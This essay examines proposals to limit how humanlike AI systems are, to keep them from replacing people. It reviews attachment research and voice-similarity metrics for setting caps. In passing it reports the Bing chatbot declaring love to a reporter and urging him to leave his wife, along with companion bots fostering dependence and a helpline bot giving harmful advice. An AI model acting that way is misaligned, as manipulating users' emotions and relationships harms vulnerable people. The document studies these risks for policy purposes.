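# Limiting How Closely AI Imitates a Person, as a Safeguard Against Replacing People

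## What would be limited, and what it is meant to prevent

Conversational AI systems answer users in ordinary language, by text or voice, and some have an animated face. Most widely used systems run on large language models, which developers train to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that people can no longer reliably tell such a model's output from human writing. *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that a few seconds of recorded audio are now enough to make a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a specific person.

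Companies sell AI systems as tutors, sales staff, therapists, friends and romantic partners. Some researchers, campaigners and regulators want developers to limit how closely these systems imitate people, so that the AI does not take a person's place. Developers would deliberately set this limit, or cap, below what the technology allows.

### Fidelity and adaptivity

Limits can apply to either of two properties. One is fidelity, which is how closely an AI's voice, face, speech or character matches that of a human or of a particular person. *Chatbots Are Not People*, a 2023 report from the US consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, lists the features that raise a chatbot's fidelity. They include the pronoun "I", hesitations such as "um", a voice with an age and an accent, a face, emojis, personal opinions, and anecdotes that imply a life outside the program.

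Adaptivity is how far an AI changes in response to its user, by remembering earlier conversations, learning preferences and adjusting its behaviour. It can vary independently of how human the AI seems. A satellite-navigation voice may sound entirely human and learn nothing about the driver, while a nameless text assistant may remember what its user has confided over years. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft's AI division, treated memory as separate from fluent language and an empathetic personality, and thought that it strengthens the sense of a lasting presence in the conversation. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) calls for regulators to cap memory between sessions in emotionally supportive chats, on the ground that it speeds up attachment, and such a cap would not change the AI's voice, face or manner of speaking.

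Fidelity also differs from anthropomorphism, which is the user's attribution of feelings or intentions to something that is not human. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish the human-like cues that designers include from how users interpret them. Developers control only the cues, and experiments are needed to show whether changing the cues changes the interpretation.

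An AI can resemble people in general or one identifiable person. Duplex, a telephone assistant that Google demonstrated in 2018, had an Irish accent, said "um" and chuckled politely, so it resembled a human being but nobody in particular. Soul Machines built a digital Jack Nicklaus to give golf lessons. An AI that imitates one identifiable person is a replica, and it also involves the person copied, who may object. Limiting likeness to an individual does little to limit likeness to people in general, because a developer could remove every trace of Nicklaus from the golf coach and still have a figure that passes for human.

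### Three kinds of substitution

Substitution means an AI taking the place of a person, who may be a particular individual, a friend or partner, or someone paid for the work.

AI could replace a particular individual, a kind of relationship, or a paid worker. In 2023 the influencer Caryn Marjorie and the startup Forever Voices released CarynAI, a chatbot based on her YouTube videos. It charged fans a dollar a minute and promised that "Caryn" had unlimited time for them. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of people who use companion chatbots (conversational AIs offered for friendship, romance or emotional support), describes a young woman who told her chatbot she was worried about still being single when she reached college. It replied in part, "you have me", and she recalled that from then on it seemed to her more like a person than a tool. Public Citizen cites the National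 Eating Disorder Association in the United States, which reportedly dismissed its helpline workers after they formed a union and replaced them with a chatbot. The association soon withdrew the chatbot because it had given harmful advice.

In the helpline case, the employer replaced the workers, and this did not require callers to grow attached to the replacement. Schneier on Security predicts that automated support will cut call-centre staffing. It also proposes that talking machines sound like machines, without limiting how sophisticated the underlying system is. A competent agent with a robotic voice would presumably still replace call-centre workers. The columnist Alan Kohler, in The New Daily (2023), supposed that manufacturers make robots look human to sell more of them as replacements for nurses, care workers and waiters, and he wanted governments to forbid the resemblance. A cap on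 looks would protect those jobs only if his guess about manufacturers' motives is right. The rest of the argument for caps applies much better to friends, partners and admired individuals than to employees.

### What a cap could do that other measures cannot

In text, a limit on imitation can be quite modest. Public Citizen compares a chatbot that writes "I understand" with one that describes itself as a system generating text without understanding it. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, suggests that a companion chatbot can offer support without claiming that it sometimes feels the same way. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) compiled an inventory of such changes, partly by asking crowdworkers to edit system outputs to seem less human-like.

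Users can set some of these limits themselves. In The Conversation's *We need to stop pretending AI is intelligent*, a researcher describes instructing his chatbots not to use his name, to refer to themselves in the third person and to speak in a flat voice. But he was already uneasy about the illusion of talking to a person. Advocates want developers to set the limits because users who enjoy that illusion have no reason to turn it off.

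The usual alternative is to label the AI as a machine. A California law that took effect in 2019 requires bots to disclose what they are in commercial transactions and political campaigns. Labels correct a false belief and are useful against fraud. Luria objects that most people who talk to chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and respond socially all the same. Public Citizen made the same point about informed users in 2023, Freire and colleagues suggest that knowing may not be enough to prevent the response, and the University of Sydney's *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* concludes that disclosure "will not be enough". If they are right, the remedy has to act on whatever triggers the response, which a cap tries to do.

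Consent to the use of a likeness protects the person copied. Marjorie agreed to CarynAI and helped market it, so her likeness was not stolen, but her consent did not protect fans who, by her own account, spent thousands of dollars within days.

A usage limit restricts how long or how often people may talk to an AI. Microsoft applied both a usage limit and a cap to its Bing chatbot in 2023, after a long session in which it generated messages declaring love for a New York Times reporter and urging him to leave his wife. The usage limit restricted the number of exchanges in each session, which shortened conversations without changing how the chatbot behaved during them. The cap toned down its expressions of emotion. Some users complained that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the product.

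### The argument in five claims

The advocates rarely set out their full case. It depends on five claims, any one of which could be false even if the other four are true.

1. The more closely an AI imitates a person, the more strongly people respond to it as they would to a person. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, hold that designs which evoke personality and warmth encourage users to treat the system as a social being, and Akbulut and colleagues cite evidence that a realistic voice earns a voice assistant more emotional trust than a synthetic one. The claim fails if the response barely varies with fidelity. ELIZA, a scripted text program of the 1960s, already drew confidences from some users, so very little imitation may be enough.

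2. These responses lead people to put the AI in a person's place. *Relationship-Centered Care* (2026) states the worry plainly: a vulnerable patient with an accessible, uncritical companion may let it stand in for the harder work of keeping up human relationships. But a person can be polite to a chatbot, or fond of it, and see friends as often as before. Causation may also run the other way, since persistently lonely people are likely to seek out virtual companions, as Akbulut and colleagues note.

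3. Putting an AI in a person's place does harm. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes this depend on what happens to users' beliefs, expectations and other relationships. One possible harm is that people who get used to unfailing attention come to expect it of human partners. Against that stands a New York woman, mentioned by Public Citizen, who "married" a chatbot on the companion app Replika. She credited it with the confidence to leave abusive partners.

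4. A cap that developers can actually build weakens the response enough to matter. A name, a voice and a face are deliberate choices, and a developer can drop them. Other cues come from training on human writing, and natural language is itself a cue. Public Citizen accepted that it may be impossible to eliminate emotional entanglement and hoped to keep it "shallow, not deep". There is a problem of reach as well: Suleyman expects that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credit will be able to assemble a convincingly person-like AI, whatever the large companies decide.

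5. The cost to good uses is acceptable. Early in 2023 Replika's maker disabled intimate conversation with its chatbots. Users grieved, a forum for them posted links to a suicide hotline, and the company restored the feature for existing customers. Taking something away from people who are already attached to it probably costs more than never offering it, so the timing of a cap belongs in this calculation too.

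Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. An experiment that finds a warmer voice raises trust is evidence about the first claim, but it does not establish whether people see less of their friends. Public debate often skips from the first claim to the third.

### From ELIZA to the calls of 2026

The worry predates today's AI by decades. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's remarks into questions. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts that some of his colleagues foresaw cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum became a critic of his own field. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he rejected tools that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", a phrase Buchanan quoted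 in a sceptical review of the time, which the blog akito-fujita (2023) reposted.

Weizenbaum, however, wanted to restrict what people use computers for, and did not propose a cap on imitation. *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly account of his thought, describes his limit on the tasks people should give to computers and his worry about programs that feign sympathy. A colder, more mechanical ELIZA would have addressed that worry, but a machine would still have been doing a therapist's work.

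Public Citizen's report proposed limits on how AI systems are designed rather than on the tasks they do. The group argued that a company can remove any human-like feature it can add. Its ten recommended policies include restrictions on human-like avatars, first-person pronouns and emojis, a ban on "counterfeit humans" in commerce, and a ban on marketing human-like AI to children. They also include repeated reminders that the user is talking to a machine, so the group saw design limits and disclosure as complements. It did not object to features such as spoken directions from a navigation device, which make the device more useful and deceive hardly anyone. The report's evidence is uneven. It includes market research that links human-like design to trust and continued use, but its evidence on friendship and romance is mostly news stories and expert warnings, and Public Citizen concedes that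 the consequences are unknown.

Several more calls for limits followed in 2025, prompted by quite different fears. Schneier on Security proposed running all synthetic speech through a ring modulator so that listeners would know at once they were hearing a machine. The philosopher Evan Selinger, concerned about manipulation, argued in Blog of the APA's *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (2025) that a system should have only the human-like qualities its core function needs, and that developers should have to justify any others. In response to a teenager's suicide, the software pioneer Dave Winer wrote that chatbots should "work and sound like a computer", as quoted in Axios' *AI's mental health fix* (2025). Suleyman asked for engineered moments that break the illusion, "perhaps by law", mainly because he feared that people would come to believe AIs are conscious and campaign for their rights.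 Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* also warns of "AI rights", which it expects companies to exploit, and it goes furthest of all because it sees no benefit in letting AI appear human.

Only some of these writers were worried about replacement, and a limit that addresses one writer's concern may do nothing for another's. Schneier wants listeners to be able to recognise an artificial voice within a second, but a lonely user could know the voice is artificial and still prefer it to human company.

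Replacement has been more central to the debate in 2026. Chinese rules in force since July forbid AI tools from damaging users' real relationships. In October, *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reported the psychologist Sherry Turkle's warning about "pretend empathy", which drew on interviews with parents whose children were convinced that a person was inside the phone. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* reviewed Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy* alongside a new history of ELIZA, a pairing that suggests the present argument descends directly from the old one.

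### The case against caps

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took the opposing position in his review of Weizenbaum's 1976 book. According to Weizenbaum's summary in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that patients treated by a computer would learn to see themselves as objects. Accepting this answer means putting an unmeasured harm to human self-understanding above patients' own reports of feeling better, and many people would not do that.

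A more general form of McCarthy's point is that an adult who knows a companion is software, likes it and pays for it has made a decision about their own private life. People weep over novels and films, and no regulator requires these to be less convincing. Selinger rejected this comparison for three reasons. A film-goer knows roughly what to expect, whereas a chatbot's workings and its owner's motives are hidden. Hamlet knows nothing about the person watching, whereas a chatbot adjusts to its user. A play also ends, while a chatbot can keep talking. These differences are real, but none of them concerns how closely a chatbot imitates a person. They support openness about commercial motives, limits on memory and some kind of stopping point, but give little reason to forbid a pleasant human voice.

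Some people have no one for an AI to replace. An April 2023 Gallup poll, which Public Citizen itself cites, estimated that 44 million Americans had significant loneliness, and the country is short of mental-health workers. For a housebound widower, the alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone. Maurich Novelli and colleagues, who are critical of companion design, acknowledge some evidence of short-term relief from loneliness. A therapist quoted in the title of a TechRadar article said that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful." If warmth and a natural voice help such people feel heard, a cap on imitation would take away some of that comfort without providing human company.

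Advocates of caps reply that someone who has no one today may have someone next year. The Yale psychologist David Klemanski, quoted by Public Citizen, feared that people might lose the drive to look for a more meaningful connection, and some of the users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* came to rely on the chatbot more as it kept making itself available. The advocates' argument is a prediction about what lonely people will do over months and years, and the opposite can happen, as it did for the woman who left her abusive partners.

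The arguments from choice and from loneliness are weak when applied to children, who cannot consent in the relevant sense and who, on Turkle's account, may not know that the AI on their phone is not a person. For adults, Selinger's version of the proposal is easier to defend than a flat ban because it lets developers make their case. For example, a company could sell a warm, natural-sounding companion to isolated older people if it showed that they were better off with it.

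## Why people grow attached to figures they know are not human

The first of the five claims behind caps is that closer imitation draws a stronger social response. Researchers studied attachment to broadcasters, fictional characters and plain computers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. Their work leaves little doubt that people can grow fond of a figure while knowing what it is, but it is much less clear whether close imitation is the reason.

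### Intimacy at a distance

In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the parasocial relationship, in which an audience member feels acquainted with a performer who does not know them. They had in mind the "personality shows" of American radio and television. Real Life's *Why Can’t We Be Friends* summarises the techniques they thought created this feeling. Cameras stayed close enough to catch every movement of the face, and the sets looked like dens and bedrooms. Performers spoke directly to the audience, anticipated its responses and shared details of their own lives. They also kept to a schedule, and Every's *The Blurred Lines of Parasocial Relationships* quotes Horton and Wohl calling such a performer's appearance "a regular and dependable event".

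Almost all of these performers were real people, so Horton and Wohl had little reason to ask what happens as a figure becomes less human. The performers differed in how they behaved towards the audience. A chatbot can do most of the same things in plain text, such as addressing the user directly, being there every evening and mentioning a bad day of its own. It could still do all of this if its developer gave it a flat voice and no face.

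One of their examples was the Lonesome Gal, a character Jean King played on a radio station in Dayton, Ohio, from the late 1940s. For fifteen minutes a week she murmured to an imagined boyfriend whom she called "sweetie" or "dreamboat". UMKC, a university in Kansas City that holds recordings of the show, reports that she won a devoted following, hid her identity until 1953 and wore a mask at public appearances. When more than fifty other stations took the programme, she adapted her scripts to each local market, a crude form of adaptivity. King's success is evidence that people can grow attached to a figure without seeing a face, but not that they can do so without hearing a natural voice, because hers was warm and entirely human.

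AURA Lab's *Parasocial Interaction* notes that Horton and Wohl drew on observation rather than experiment. They therefore could not show which of the techniques mattered most, or whether any one would have been enough.

### When the figure answers back

Horton and Wohl called the parasocial relationship "one-sided, nondialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Little of this description fits a chatbot. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) argues that researchers should stop using the word "parasocial" for conversational AI. Each turn in a chat depends on the one before, user and machine both steer the conversation, and many systems adapt to the user. Banks counts this as reciprocity, using a deliberately minimal definition in which each side's contribution must depend on the other's but neither side needs to have intentions.

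Banks answers the objection that users merely project feelings onto a machine by noting that people do the same with their dogs, and nobody calls those relationships parasocial. A dog presumably does feel something about its owner, which weakens the comparison. But Banks is right about the structure of the exchange, which matters more for caps on imitation than whether the relationship is called parasocial.

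A chatbot can respond when a user says he has had a bad week, whereas the Lonesome Gal could only guess that a listener had. It can do this without a face or a voice. People also seem to feel obligated to something that replies to them, whereas Horton and Wohl thought that audiences owed performers nothing and could switch off. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people who were emotionally involved with a conversational AI, most of them women in their late teens or twenties. Five described guilt at neglecting the AI or anger when they disagreed with it. Thirty-three described distress or other bad feelings when it became unavailable or lost its memory of them.

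All of this could happen even when people knew what the AI was. Fourteen of the interviewees acknowledged that it was a program running on data, though some also spoke of it as conscious. Chen and colleagues call this state of mind "emotional realism", meaning that a person treats the relationship as real because their feelings are real.

### Social rules and plain computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether established findings about how people treat one another still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In a study that Nass, Moon and Carney published in 1999, thirty participants worked with a text-only computer, then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favorably, much as people give kinder feedback to someone who asks about their own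 work. Thirty more participants behaved the same way with computers that spoke.

Nass and Moon concluded in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers out of habit. A few cues, such as language and turn-taking, are enough to trigger this habit, even when people don't believe the machine has feelings. Participants usually denied responding to computers socially. This account, which became known as "computers are social actors," gives reason to doubt that a plainer interface will stop people from responding socially.

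Politeness is not the same as attachment, though, and Chen and colleagues observe that the account does not explain why some exchanges become intimate over time. The account may also be out of date. When Heyselaar repeated the original experiment for *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), participants no longer treated a desktop computer as a social partner, and she suggested that the effect may hold only for new technology. If the response fades with familiarity, people might show less of it each year toward an AI that behaves like ordinary software, and the same could happen with lifelike AI once people are used to it.

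### Knowledge, loneliness and the need to predict

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why some people do it more than others. It has three factors: a person's knowledge of humans, their need for social contact and their need to predict what the thing will do. These factors have quite different implications for limits on how closely AI imitates a person.

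People know more about being human than about being anything else. When something looks, moves or talks like a person, they draw on this knowledge first, and they correct their impression only if they know something better and make the effort to apply it. Freire and colleagues report an evolutionary explanation for the habit, which is that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is far less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. If this part of the theory is right, caps on human likeness should work, because people are less likely to think of a human when there are fewer human-like cues. Teaching people how chatbots produce their replies should help too.

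The need for contact, however, may make a cap less effective. Epley and colleagues reported in 2008 that lonelier people credited gadgets with more of a mind, and that people whom the experimenters had made to feel lonely expressed stronger belief in supernatural agents. Lonely users may therefore imagine the human qualities that a developer leaves out. If so, a cap would do least for the people its advocates most want to protect. The theory does not specify how much less it would help them, and a lonely person might equally be more sensitive to each cue that remains.

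When people need to predict behaviour that puzzles them, they explain it by moods and intentions. In a 2010 paper, Waytz and colleagues found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to credit the computers with minds of their own. A limit on imitation could therefore backfire if it makes a chatbot erratic, for instance by having it drop its persona at odd moments. Banks cites research in which users treated an AI companion's glitches as part of its personality. A plain system should work better if it behaves consistently.

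### How little imitation is enough

Very simple figures can set off the response. Freire and colleagues cite an animation that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers in the 1940s, in which a few triangles and a circle moved around a screen. Viewers described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. They saw intentions in shapes that resembled people only in how they moved.

ELIZA went further, because people confided in it, even though it communicated only through typed text and had almost no memory. Weizenbaum recalled in his 1976 book that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after only a few exchanges with it. When he suggested storing conversations to examine them later, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. In his 1966 paper, he had explained why a therapist was easy for a program to imitate.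 If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users likewise supplied much of the meaning in their conversations with it.

The accounts of how people reacted to ELIZA are anecdotes from its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, who found the reactions alarming, and nobody counted the users who quickly lost interest. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, maintain that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but not with a large language model. On that view, ELIZA is evidence that sparse text can start a social response, but sustaining it for months may take far better imitation.

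People can stay attached to fictional characters for years. In a 1956 passage quoted in The Blaze's *Para Bonding*, Horton and Wohl included "a character in a story" among the figures whom audiences meet as if in person. Eyal and Cohen (2006) surveyed 279 students after the last episode of the television series *Friends* and found that the strength of the felt relationship with a favourite character was the best predictor of distress at losing it. Those characters had human actors' faces and voices, but the 71 online discussions about love or desire for fictional characters that Karhulahti and Välisalo (2021) analysed also covered drawn ones from Japanese comics and animation. Participants generally knew that the character could not love them back. Some preferred drawn characters because their attractive qualities were exaggerated beyond anything a human could offer, which is nearly the opposite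 of what advocates of plain design would hope.

In an early and influential study of companion chatbots, Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analyzed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users, written between 2017 and 2021. They found emotional dependence that resembled dependence in human relationships. It differed from dependence on a game or a phone because users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. The chatbot's animated avatar would not have passed for a person, so a realistic face can hardly have been the cause. But Replika had other human-like cues: it had a name and a persona, and it often claimed to have feelings.

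The posts come from people who cared enough about Replika to write about it in public, and the researchers kept only those relevant to mental health. The posts are evidence that a kind of attachment exists and of what it is like, but they can't show how common it is, and they include no comparison with users of a plainer chatbot. Chen and colleagues' interviews have the same weakness, since they recruited only people who already used AI for emotional purposes. Notably, though, the two systems their interviewees used most were Doubao and DeepSeek, which are general-purpose assistants rather than dedicated companion apps.

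In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations instead of recollections. They use "emotional overreliance" to mean reliance on an AI that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may signal it and, separately, 35 harms. They applied the taxonomy to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and from Character.AI, a service where people chat with a wide range of characters. They left out pure role-play.

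At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations. The two most common were telling the AI about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion, which many people would consider ordinary use of a companion app, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. Only 9.8% of users' turns contained any of the behaviours, and five conversations accounted for about three-fifths of those turns. Harms linked to the AI appeared in 10.5% of conversations. Users said they had no need to talk to other people just five times in more than 12,000 turns, and this was the item on the list closest to substitution.

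The low counts are only mildly reassuring. Donors chose what to hand over, and someone who has drifted away from friends may never tell a chatbot. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median history covered a tenth of a day, which is too short to show attachment developing. Nguyen and colleagues also did not compare more and less human-like systems, so their taxonomy describes what users do but not which cues lead them to do it.

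### Whether a plain figure would be any safer

These findings give critics of caps a good argument. If moving triangles, a teletype and a general-purpose assistant can all draw out social feeling, a developer who removes a chatbot's face and natural voice may be removing features that attachment never needed. There may also be a limit to how plain a chatbot can get. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, identified 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in ChatGPT's replies. Their examples include a polite apology, the phrase "I think", and even a sentence that begins "As an AI language model" and then says "I can understand". If people's social response is already near its maximum with text like this, cosmetic caps would take something away from users and achieve nothing.

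A bolder version of the argument holds that a plain design strengthens attachment. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write that users often project their emotions more easily onto an AI with no definite appearance than onto a visible figure. They reason that a text-only or voice-only system responds steadily and without the friction of real life, whereas a visible virtual human limits what the user can imagine. The lawyers cite no experiments for this, but it agrees with an older idea about human correspondents. In 1996 the communication scholar Joseph Walther argued that people who know each other only through text can feel closer than people who meet, partly because each fills the gaps in what they know with flattering guesses.

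The same lawyers also expect the risks to rise as figures become more lifelike. They think dependence grows markedly when an AI has a realistic face, voice and expression, especially when it appears as a particular person such as a celebrity or a dead relative. Their views are consistent if people can become attached by two routes, either by filling in a plain system with fantasy or by responding to a realistic one that requires little of it. In that case, a partial cap on realism could move users from one route to the other.

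The reply to the critics is that they have shown only that sparse cues can be enough for some people. Further cues could still make attachment stronger or more common. Nearly all the evidence that sparse cues are enough comes from people who did respond or grow attached. The case for a cap depends on how many more people would have done so, and how much more strongly, if the figure had been more human. Neither the secretary's request for privacy nor the 582 forum posts can be used to estimate that.

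Users also seem to notice when the imitation falls short. In eight of the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, people became upset because the AI failed to play its part. One man had just told Replika that his wife was cheating on him. When it responded by asking for his name, he demanded that it pretend to be human for once. The imitation was already good enough for him to confide in it, but he plainly wanted more. It seems reasonable to guess that a better imitation would have made him more attached.

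Attachment could rise steadily as a figure becomes more humanlike, or climb quickly and then level off. It could also fall at some point, as it does for almost-human faces under the "uncanny valley" hypothesis. The pattern may differ between a face and a claim to have feelings. If attachment rises steadily, every reduction in likeness helps a little, but if it levels off early, only drastic limits help. To tell these patterns apart, experimenters need to randomly assign people to versions of one system that differ in a single cue. Researchers have done this by steering a language model towards or away from relationship-seeking replies.

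## How closeness to a person is measured, and how a limit could be set

To limit imitation, a developer has to decide how much likeness is too much, and a regulator has to be able to measure likeness to check the result. Engineers already have usable measures of likeness to one identifiable person, mostly from the software that banks use to recognise customers by voice. Likeness to people in general is harder to measure. Many advocates of limits are worried about attachment, which is different from both kinds of likeness.

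### Likeness to one person

Speaker-verification software checks whether two recordings come from the same person. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that describes the voice. Developers train the network on thousands of speakers so that recordings of one person get similar lists and recordings of different people get dissimilar ones. The software treats the two lists as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) explains that this cosine is one of two standard scores for systems that clone a voice from a single sample.

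Face-recognition software does much the same with photographs. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used a face-recognition network, ArcFace, to calculate how similar the faces in its experiment were to one another. A developer could use such a score to cap an avatar's likeness to a particular actor, though a score based on still images doesn't measure how a face moves.

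Closeness can also be measured by asking people. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), 25 listeners rated the similarity of paired recordings from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("very similar"). They were told to consider background noise and acoustic conditions as well as the speaker, so they might have rated two clips from the same room as more similar than the voices alone were. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked only whether two clips came from the same speaker. They collected 124,876 answers from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures, and used the share of "same" answers as the score.

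Tang and Groh's listeners judged a voice clone and a real recording of the person copied to be the same speaker 59% of the time. Clones were more convincing in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), where listeners took the clone and the original for the same person about 80% of the time. Differences in the recordings probably explain part of the gap. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips through one web application, and the median listener matched two real clips of the same speaker every time. Tang and Groh took their clips from interviews and podcasts, and their listeners matched two different real recordings of one person only 69% of the time, ten percentage points above the rate for clones.

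A persona can also copy what someone would say. Researchers test this by asking the person and the AI the same questions and counting how often their answers agree. People sometimes change their answers when asked again, so the fairest comparison is with the person's own consistency. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model matched the interviewees' answers to a long-running social survey 85% as well as the interviewees matched their own answers two weeks later.

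That figure can make the copy seem closer than it is, because some agreement requires no knowledge of the individual. If nine people in ten answer a question the same way, a model can be right 90% of the time by always giving that answer. A cap on a persona would have to limit the agreement beyond what the model could achieve by guessing from the person's age and background. Survey answers also leave out humour, turns of phrase and shared memories, which probably matter more to a bereaved relative than the dead person's political views.

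### Writing the limit down

For a voice, a cap could take this form:

similarity to the target ≤ *t*, and intelligibility ≥ *q*

The second condition is necessary because pure static would satisfy the first. Developers usually measure intelligibility by running a speech recogniser on the synthetic speech and calculating the word error rate, which is the percentage of words the recogniser adds, leaves out or replaces. If *q* is 95%, the error rate can be at most 5%. A developer may use any voice that meets both conditions, however human it sounds.

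To choose *t*, engineers collect many pairs of recordings, some from the same speaker and some from different speakers, and calculate the cosine for each pair. The two sets of scores overlap, so any threshold will result in some errors. *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024* (2024) defines a false alarm as a different-speaker pair that scores above the threshold, and a miss as a same-speaker pair that scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. The equal error rate, a common summary of how well a system works, is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm and miss rates are equal.

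A cap does not have to be set at that point, because the two possible errors have different consequences. If *t* is too high, the developer can release a voice that people recognise as the target. If it is too low, the rule forbids voices that merely resemble the target, including the natural voice of an actor who sounds similar. A cautious regulator might set *t* so that 95% of same-speaker pairs score above it. A permitted voice would then match the target less closely than nearly all real recordings of the target match one another.

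Readers can interpret the number only if they know which network produced it. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) notes that the values may also depend on how the software extracts the embeddings. Barrington and colleagues paired each speaker with the most similar other speaker in their group, and the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 on their network. Yet the median listener mistook such pairs for one person only 11% of the time. With that network, a limit of 0.40 would rule out many voices that people can easily tell apart.

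### An illustrative example

Suppose that a developer wants to move a cloned voice away from its target by blending it with a stock voice. The figures here are illustrative. The two voices have a cosine similarity of 0.15, and the threshold for "same person" is 0.40. Each voice is a vector of length 1, and the developer gives the target a weight of *w* and the stock voice a weight of 1 − *w*. The blend's similarity to the target is then:

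(*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*)) / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 0.30*w*(1 − *w*))

An equal blend of the target and another person (*w* = 0.5) still scores 0.575 / √0.575, or about 0.76, which is far above the threshold. To bring the score down to 0.40, the developer has to reduce the target's weight to about 0.22.

This is because the cosine falls slowly over small angles. A cosine of 0.15 between the two voices means they are about 81 degrees apart, so an equal blend is about 41 degrees from the target. The threshold of 0.40 is at about 66 degrees, so the blend has to be roughly four-fifths of the way to the stock voice to reach it. A developer who promised a "half-and-half" voice would offer little protection by this measure.

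Human listeners seem less easily convinced. Tang and Groh tested 8,100 blends they made with a commercial voice-mixing tool. When the target's weight was close to one half, listeners said in 37% of answers that the blend and a real recording of the target were the same speaker. The figure was 55% for the unmixed clone. It was 24%, about the same as for two different people, when the target's weight was at most 0.10. The near-equal blend was therefore a little more than halfway from the clone's figure to the figure for different people. The comparison with the worked example is loose, because the tool may not mix voices by averaging the vectors a verification network would produce. The two speakers in each blend also shared a gender, an age bracket and a broad accent group.

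Engineers already use a constraint of this kind for a different purpose. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for software that disguises a speaker while keeping the words and the emotion. Entrants had to push the equal error rate of a verification system above 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and the organisers ranked those that did by word error rate and by how well emotion survived. *Listen to the Features* (2026) reports that the simulated attacker in the 2026 competition can train a verification system against the disguise. Caps would need a similarly demanding test, because a voice adjusted until it passes one fixed network may still sound like the target to people who know the target.

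### Whether software can stand in for listeners

Listening panels are slow and expensive, so a regulator would prefer to use software. A network's accuracy in verifying speakers' identities is a poor guide to which one to use. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained speaker networks under 35 conditions and compared their scores with people's ratings of how alike different speakers sound. Verification accuracy had almost no relation to agreement with the listeners, with a rank correlation of 0.07. The training method mattered much more. The best methods produced over three times as much agreement as the worst, without making verification less accurate.

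Networks that spread speakers over fewer dimensions agreed better with listeners' ratings. When the researchers reduced one network's embedding from 192 numbers to three, its correlation with the ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but it became much worse at verification. A network that is good at detecting impostors may rely on fine differences that people do not notice, which makes its scores a poor measure of whether a voice will remind someone of their mother.

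Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, reached a compatible result with 43 existing models. The models' similarity scores matched human ratings only partly, and the degree of match varied widely between models. The best of the eleven models that Tang and Groh tested explained 61% of the variation in listeners' answers that any model could have explained. They also found that, at the same high cosine similarity, a clone and its target sounded less alike than two real recordings did. A cosine limit chosen using real recordings would therefore tend to be too strict for clones, at least for those made by the one commercial system that supplied most of the data.

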